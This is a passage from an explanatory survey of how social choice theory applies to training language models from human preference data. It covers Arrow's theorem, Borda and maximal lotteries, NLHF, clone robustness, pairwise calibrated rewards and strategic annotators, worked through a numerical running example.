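where s_g is group g's share of the population. At ρ = 1, W is the average. It approaches the Nash product as ρ approaches 0 and the minimum as ρ falls towards −∞. *GTAlign* (2025) uses this family to balance the welfare of the user and the language model, and settles on the square root of their product. Applied to the groups in the running example, it gives the following lotteries.

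| ρ | Probability of a (otherwise c) | Majority gets | Minority gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 5 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1.72 | 2.13 | 1.89 |
| 0 | 60% | 1.80 | 2.00 | 1.88 |
| −1 | 61% | 1.84 | 1.94 | 1.88 |
| −∞ | 62.5% | 1.875 | 1.875 | 1.875 |

Most of the change happens between ρ = 1 and ρ = 0.5. Giving moderate priority to the worse-off produces nearly the same lottery as the minimum, so in this case a developer doesn't need to decide exactly how much priority to give. In the example with the bland response, however, the choice between the Nash product and the minimum makes a very large difference.

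A weighted mix of the average and the minimum is easier to explain, and Ramesh and colleagues propose a similar trade-off for training losses. In the running example without d, the mix favours b over the other single responses once the minimum has more than 25% of the weight. If the developer allows lotteries, any weight on the minimum above 6.25% moves the policy directly from c to the 5/8 lottery. Without a KL penalty to smooth the change, tuning the weight may have no effect at first and then a large one.

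A third option is to maximise the average subject to a floor for every group. If each group must get at least 1, the best lottery in the running example writes a with probability 1/3 and c with probability 2/3. The majority gets 1, the minority 3.33 and the average is 1.93. Like the minimum, the floor requires a common zero point, and some groups may be unable to reach it. The 1% in the earlier example get at most 0.2 whatever the policy writes, so no policy would meet a floor of 1.

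## Which voting principles can guide the choice without comparable utilities?

The average, the minimum and the Nash product all depend on some assumption about how one person's utilities relate to another's. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, offers a way to avoid such assumptions. A developer can list principles that refer only to people's choices, such as "a response that everyone prefers must rank higher", and look for a rule that satisfies them. But in the running example, such a rule can't favour c on the grounds that the minority gains so much from it.

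### Arrow's theorem and the main principles

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, describe five people who choose a colour. Two prefer red to green and green to blue. The other three prefer blue to red and red to green. Borda, the rule that standard reward-model training follows, gives red 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Red therefore wins, although three of the five put blue first. Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two.

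This outcome breaks several principles that voting theorists consider desirable:

- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers red to green, red ranks above green. Borda does satisfy this one.
- Majority consistency: if three of five people put blue first, blue wins.
- Condorcet consistency: a response that beats every rival head to head wins. In the running example this is a, which beats b with 56.4% of choices and c with 57.4%.
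- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: whether red ranks above blue depends only on how people rank those two, so green can't matter.
- Independence of clones: a second, nearly identical version of red doesn't help red against blue. Green acts as such a clone here, since it comes directly after red in everyone's ranking.
- Proportionality: if 60% of people like a best and 40% like c best, the policy writes a 60% of the time and c 40%.

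No rule satisfies all of these principles. In the running example, Condorcet consistency requires the policy always to write a, while proportionality requires a mixture. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that even a few principles can be incompatible. Suppose a rule must turn any combination of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. If it satisfies Pareto optimality and independence of irrelevant alternatives, it must be a dictatorship, in which one fixed person's ranking always prevails.

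Majority voting on each pair satisfies both conditions, but it doesn't always produce a ranking. Suppose Ana ranks red, blue, green; Bob ranks green, red, blue; and Carla ranks blue, green, red. Red then beats blue, blue beats green, and green beats red, each by two votes to one. A reward model can't represent this cycle, because its scores always put the responses in order. A developer can avoid Arrow's conclusion by giving up one of the conditions or by letting the rule choose a lottery instead of a ranking.

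### How a linear reward can overrule everyone

Borda satisfies Pareto optimality when training can set every reward freely, but real reward models compute rewards from features of the text. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) show that Pareto optimality can fail when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For every loss in a broad class of convex functions, including the standard logistic loss, they construct a population in which the fitted model ranks one response above another even though everyone prefers the second.

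Their construction uses three responses and a near-copy of each. The table gives a numerical version. The majority (60%) puts weights of 1 and 4 on the two features, and the minority puts weights of −1 and 0. Everyone always picks the response they value more, and annotators compare all 15 pairs equally often.

| Response | Features | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
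| a | (2, 1) | 6.0 | −2.0 | 0.53 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| b | (1, 1) | 5.0 | −1.0 | 0.31 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

Everyone prefers c′ to c, yet c gets the higher reward. Choices split 60 to 40 on each pair of a, b and c. The loss is lowest when these three responses are roughly evenly spaced, which requires a weight of 0.22 on the first feature and only 0.09 on the second. Response c′ has slightly less of the first feature than c, so it gets a lower reward. The majority cares much more about the second feature, but this shows only in the comparison between c′ and c. Because those two responses are so similar, ranking them correctly would hardly reduce the loss.

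Replacing each pair's votes with the majority's choice doesn't solve the problem. Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule that looks only at which response wins each pair violates Pareto optimality for some population. They propose a rule that also uses unanimous preferences:

1. Count how many rivals each response beats by majority vote, which is its Copeland score.
2. Keep only the rankings that some linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference.
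3. Give first place to the response with the highest score among those that can take it. Then fill second place in the same way, and so on.

The rule satisfies Pareto optimality and majority consistency, and a developer can compute it by solving a series of small linear programs. In the table's example, it returns exactly the majority's ranking, so c′ moves above c but the minority has no other influence.

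Ge and colleagues present the rule as theory and don't claim that it outperforms current methods. Unanimity is hard to establish from a sample, since twenty annotators will all agree 36% of the time even if 5% of the population dissents. The rule also produces only a ranking, but a KL-penalised policy needs meaningful gaps between rewards. Changing the usual loss may be more practical. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a result by Hollender and Kraiczy that suitably reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss restores both Pareto optimality and agreement with the majority's ranking.

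### Paraphrases as clones

Elections rarely have two nearly identical candidates, but language models often write paraphrases of the same response. In the earlier example with y₁, y₂ and y₃, the top response changed once y₃'s share of the sample passed 3.7%. If y₃ starts at 2% and the developer adds one paraphrase for each copy of it, their combined share rises to 3.9%, which is enough to change the winner.

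Procaccia and colleagues call a training method robust to clones if adding a response almost identical to an existing one gives both almost the same reward and barely changes the other rewards. Standard training doesn't meet these conditions. They fix this by weighting each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other sampled response. Ten paraphrases of one answer then have roughly the same total weight as a single version would have had.

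They prove that the weighted loss is robust if it includes a small penalty on large rewards and win rates change smoothly as the text changes. But the developer has to choose how to measure distance between responses. Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that the developer must then decide when two responses count as close, instead of detecting duplicates. Two medical answers that differ only in the word "not" should be far apart, but many similarity measures would treat them as near-copies.

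### Maximal lotteries and NLHF

We can find a maximal lottery without ranking the responses. The margin M(y, z) is the share of choices between y and z that go to y, minus the share that go to z. A lottery p is maximal if, for every other lottery q, the average margin is at least zero when we draw y from p and z from q.

We can find such a lottery by solving a game. Two players each pick a response, and the first player's payoff is the margin of their response over the other's. A maximal lottery is a strategy that does as well as possible against the best counter-strategy. These are the payoffs in the running example:

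| First player's response | Against a | Against b | Against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.127 | 0.148 |
| b | −0.127 | 0 | 0.005 |
| c | −0.148 | −0.005 | 0 |

Whatever the opponent picks, a has the highest payoff, so the maximal lottery always picks a and the minority gets nothing. In the cycle with Ana, Bob and Carla, every colour loses to another, and the maximal lottery gives each a probability of one third. In theory, standard training would give the three colours equal rewards, but small random errors would then put one of them first.

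Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) applies the same game to whole policies. It relies on a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how often people would choose the first. Training repeatedly improves the policy against earlier versions of itself. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that NLHF approximates a maximal lottery, and they argue for NLHF partly because maximal lotteries satisfy versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to lotteries. Gölz and colleagues showed that NLHF also has the best worst-case distortion.

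In practice, each player also pays a KL penalty. A player whose opponent uses policy π′ then does best with

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(P(y beats π′)/λ),

and at equilibrium both players use the same policy. With λ = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the equilibrium in the running example writes a 50% of the time, b 26% and c 24%. RLHF with the same λ writes a 89% of the time, mainly because rewards are on the log-odds scale, where the differences are about four times as large. The same value of λ therefore means different things in the two methods.

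Maximal lotteries ignore exact duplicates, but Halpern and colleagues warn in their survey that near-duplicates can change the lottery however close the copies are. A policy can also switch completely from one response to another when a few people change their minds. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that if slightly more than half of people prefer one of two responses, both RLHF and NLHF without a KL penalty produce a policy that writes that response every time.

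### Reward functions that vote like the population

Some targets preserve the disagreement instead of resolving it. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small set of weighted reward functions. Each function counts as a vote for the response it scores higher. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of votes for a response equals the share of annotators who prefer it. The calibration error is the average squared difference between these shares.

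In the running example, a single function that ranks a, b, c has an error of 0.21, because it predicts that a wins every vote when a really wins just over half. Adding a second function with the opposite ranking, and weighting the two at 55% and 45%, reduces the error to 0.001. In general, the number of functions needed for an error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard even for a single prompt with known win rates, so the researchers build an approximate one step by step. They train each new reward model on the remaining error, then reweight the set.

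In their experiments, the sets had a lower calibration error than the best possible single reward function that always picks the same answer from a given pair. That is a weak baseline, because such a function can only predict 0% or 100%. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicts probabilities and nearly matches the running example's win rates. The set's advantage is that each member represents a coherent view. A developer can train a policy on each member, then show users several answers, let them pick a policy, or draw one at random according to the weights.

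Some functions in the set might reflect extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove outliers without losing much calibration. An outlier is a function that disagrees with people much more often than the best single function does. This guarantee is useful mainly when people mostly agree with each other. For example, suppose an outlier must disagree with people at least three times as often as the best function. If the best function disagrees with them a third of the time, no function can be an outlier, however objectionable the views it reflects.

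### Giving each favourite its share

Random dictatorship is the simplest proportional rule. It draws a person at random and returns their favourite response, so in the running example it returns a 60% of the time and c 40%. The Nash product selects the same lottery, because each group values the other's favourite at zero, but random dictatorship doesn't need a common zero point. Random dictatorship never returns the compromise b, because it counts only first choices and b is nobody's first choice.

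Kim and colleagues relax the rule in two ways. First, each response's probability must be at least some fraction of the share of people who like it best. Second, they limit manipulation. A group that makes up a share w of the population can't, by misreporting its preferences, raise its favourite's probability above γw + 1 − γ, for some constant γ between 0 and 1. A group can therefore raise that probability to 1 only if it includes everyone. RLHF and NLHF violate both conditions.

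Pairwise win rates don't show how many people rank each option first. Suppose half the population ranks the options a, b, c and the other half ranks them c, b, a. Every pair is then tied, as it would be if all six possible rankings were equally common. But nobody in the first population ranks b first, while a third of the second does. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which first-choice shares are compatible with the win rates and construct a policy from this range.

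The range can be wide. If the running example's win rates came from people with fixed rankings, the share who like response a best could be anywhere from 14% to 56%. The true share, 60%, is outside this range because the method assumes that people never pick the response they like less. When people sometimes do, the win rates move towards 50%, and ignoring this noise leads to wrong estimates of the groups' sizes.

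### What anonymous comparisons identify

A voting rule is identifiable from anonymous comparisons if a developer can compute its outcome from the pairwise win rates, which are the only information such data contain.

| Rule or target | What it requires | Identifiable from anonymous comparisons? | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | Win rates and sampling shares | Yes | a |
| Copeland | The winner of each pair | Yes | a |
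| Maximal lottery | Win rates | Yes, apart from exact ties | a |
| Pairwise calibration | Win rates | A matching set, but not the real groups | a, b, c and c, b, a at about 55:45 |
| Random dictatorship | Each person's favourite | No | 60% a, 40% c |

These answers are much more favourable than those for the average or the minimum. But the majority here is of choices, which may not be a majority of people. In population P, described earlier, 75% of people prefer A, yet A wins only half the comparisons because the minority chooses more reliably. For the same reason, win rates can't establish unanimity when choices are noisy. A response that wins 60% of the time could be everyone's mild preference or the strong preference of a little over half.

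Random dictatorship becomes identifiable if the developer asks each annotator for their favourite response instead of a comparison. Annotators can easily pick a favourite from three responses, but they cannot do so from the millions a model can write.

### Richer representations and cycles

Features determine which responses a reward model can tell apart, and so which disagreements it has to fit. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess loss, meaning its loss above the lowest level possible with perfect knowledge of the win rates, into two parts:

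excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost.

The embedding loss occurs when the features describe different responses identically, while the agreement cost comes from win rates that no single reward can reproduce, even if the features distinguish every response.

Suppose y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₁, each two-thirds of the time. If the model has only one feature, and it doesn't distinguish y₁ from y₃, the model must give them equal rewards. A second feature separates them but also reveals the cycle, which no rewards can fit, because the log-odds around it add up to 3·log 2 while differences in reward around any cycle add up to zero. Dong and colleagues conclude that richer features reduce the loss from failing to distinguish responses but tend to increase the loss from cycles, so both very small and very large representations can be poor choices.

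The split is exact. In this example, the best reward has an excess loss of about 0.057 per pair with either set of features, so the second feature only moves loss from one part to the other. If the final layer can compute any function of the features, adding features can't raise the lowest achievable loss, because that layer can ignore them. But in experiments on synthetic data and three preference datasets, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate number of features. Limited data or a restricted final layer may explain this. Once the agreement cost dominates, a larger reward model won't help, and the developer needs a preference model, several rewards or a personalised one.

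### Strategic answers

Even if a voting rule works well when annotators answer honestly, they may gain by misreporting their preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists this incentive as an open problem for Borda-like rules.

In the running example, the minority can gain by exaggerating. Suppose its members always pick the response they prefer, whereas honest answers would include some noise. Then b narrowly beats a, c narrowly beats b, and a still beats c. NLHF without a KL penalty produces b 79% of the time and a and c about 10% each. The minority's expected utility rises from 0 to 1.7, while the majority's falls from 3 to 1.5. If the majority exaggerates too, NLHF again produces a every time, and the choices no longer reveal anything about how much people care.

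Exaggeration alone doesn't change the winner under standard training, because option a still has the highest Borda score. But if the minority also claims to prefer b to c, b's score rises to 0.70 and a's falls to 0.53, so the minority gets its second choice instead of its last. With a rule that averages reported utilities, the majority could make option a win by overstating its utilities by 12%. These gains require a large group to act together, and one annotator among thousands would hardly change the result.

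A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that, when utilities are linear in known features, random dictatorship is strategy-proof, and so is a family of rules that decide each choice between two responses by a separate vote. Each vote records only which response a person prefers, so exaggerating the strength of a preference has no effect.

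Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that RLHF on pooled comparisons is strategy-proof if annotators choose without noise, the model faces the same mix of pairs in use as in training, and it picks each response with the probability that the reward model predicts. The model then behaves, on average, as if it drew a random annotator for each decision and followed their choice. Neither calculation above meets these conditions, because the policies there don't simply choose between two given responses with the predicted probabilities. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead study annotators who manipulate noisy labels, and propose a median of maximum-likelihood estimates, which is approximately strategy-proof.

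Strategy-proofness lowers average utility. Random dictatorship's distortion has no upper limit, since it mostly follows a large majority with a weak preference even when a few people care enormously about the opposite. In the running example the loss is small, as random dictatorship gives an average utility of 1.88, compared with 2.0 for c. Wojtowicz and colleagues also found limited losses in data on kidney allocation, food donation, chatbot responses and trolley problems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a similar trade-off between honest reporting and the quality of the final policy, and notes that payment schemes can encourage truthful answers even when nobody knows the correct one.

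### Where the analogy with voting breaks down

An election has a fixed list of candidates, and each voter can rank them all. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that annotators see only a few samples from an unlimited set of responses, and that the reward model must score responses nobody has judged. Even one prompt with 100 responses has 4,950 pairs, and estimating each pair's win rate with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points would take nearly two million comparisons. Developers therefore apply voting rules to a model's predictions of how people would vote, and a guarantee about the rule doesn't cover errors in the predictions.

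Some principles also change meaning when the output is a score instead of a winner. Dai and Fleisig translate Condorcet consistency into a requirement that one response score higher than another if its average utility is higher by some margin. This is a sensible condition for a reward model, but it brings back the comparisons between people's utilities that a voting principle was supposed to avoid. Dai and Fleisig consider strategy-proofness less urgent than it is in elections, and suggest that unclear instructions, poor incentives and cognitive biases are more common problems than deliberate manipulation.

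Voters in an election have to live with the result, but annotators seldom represent the people affected, some of whom never use the model. Whoever recruits the annotators therefore influences the outcome before any voting rule applies. If the two groups in the running example supplied equal numbers of annotators, instead of 60% and 40%, c would win 52% of choices against a and 58% against b. Borda, Copeland and the maximal lottery would then all select c, the response that most of the population likes least, while still satisfying the same principles.
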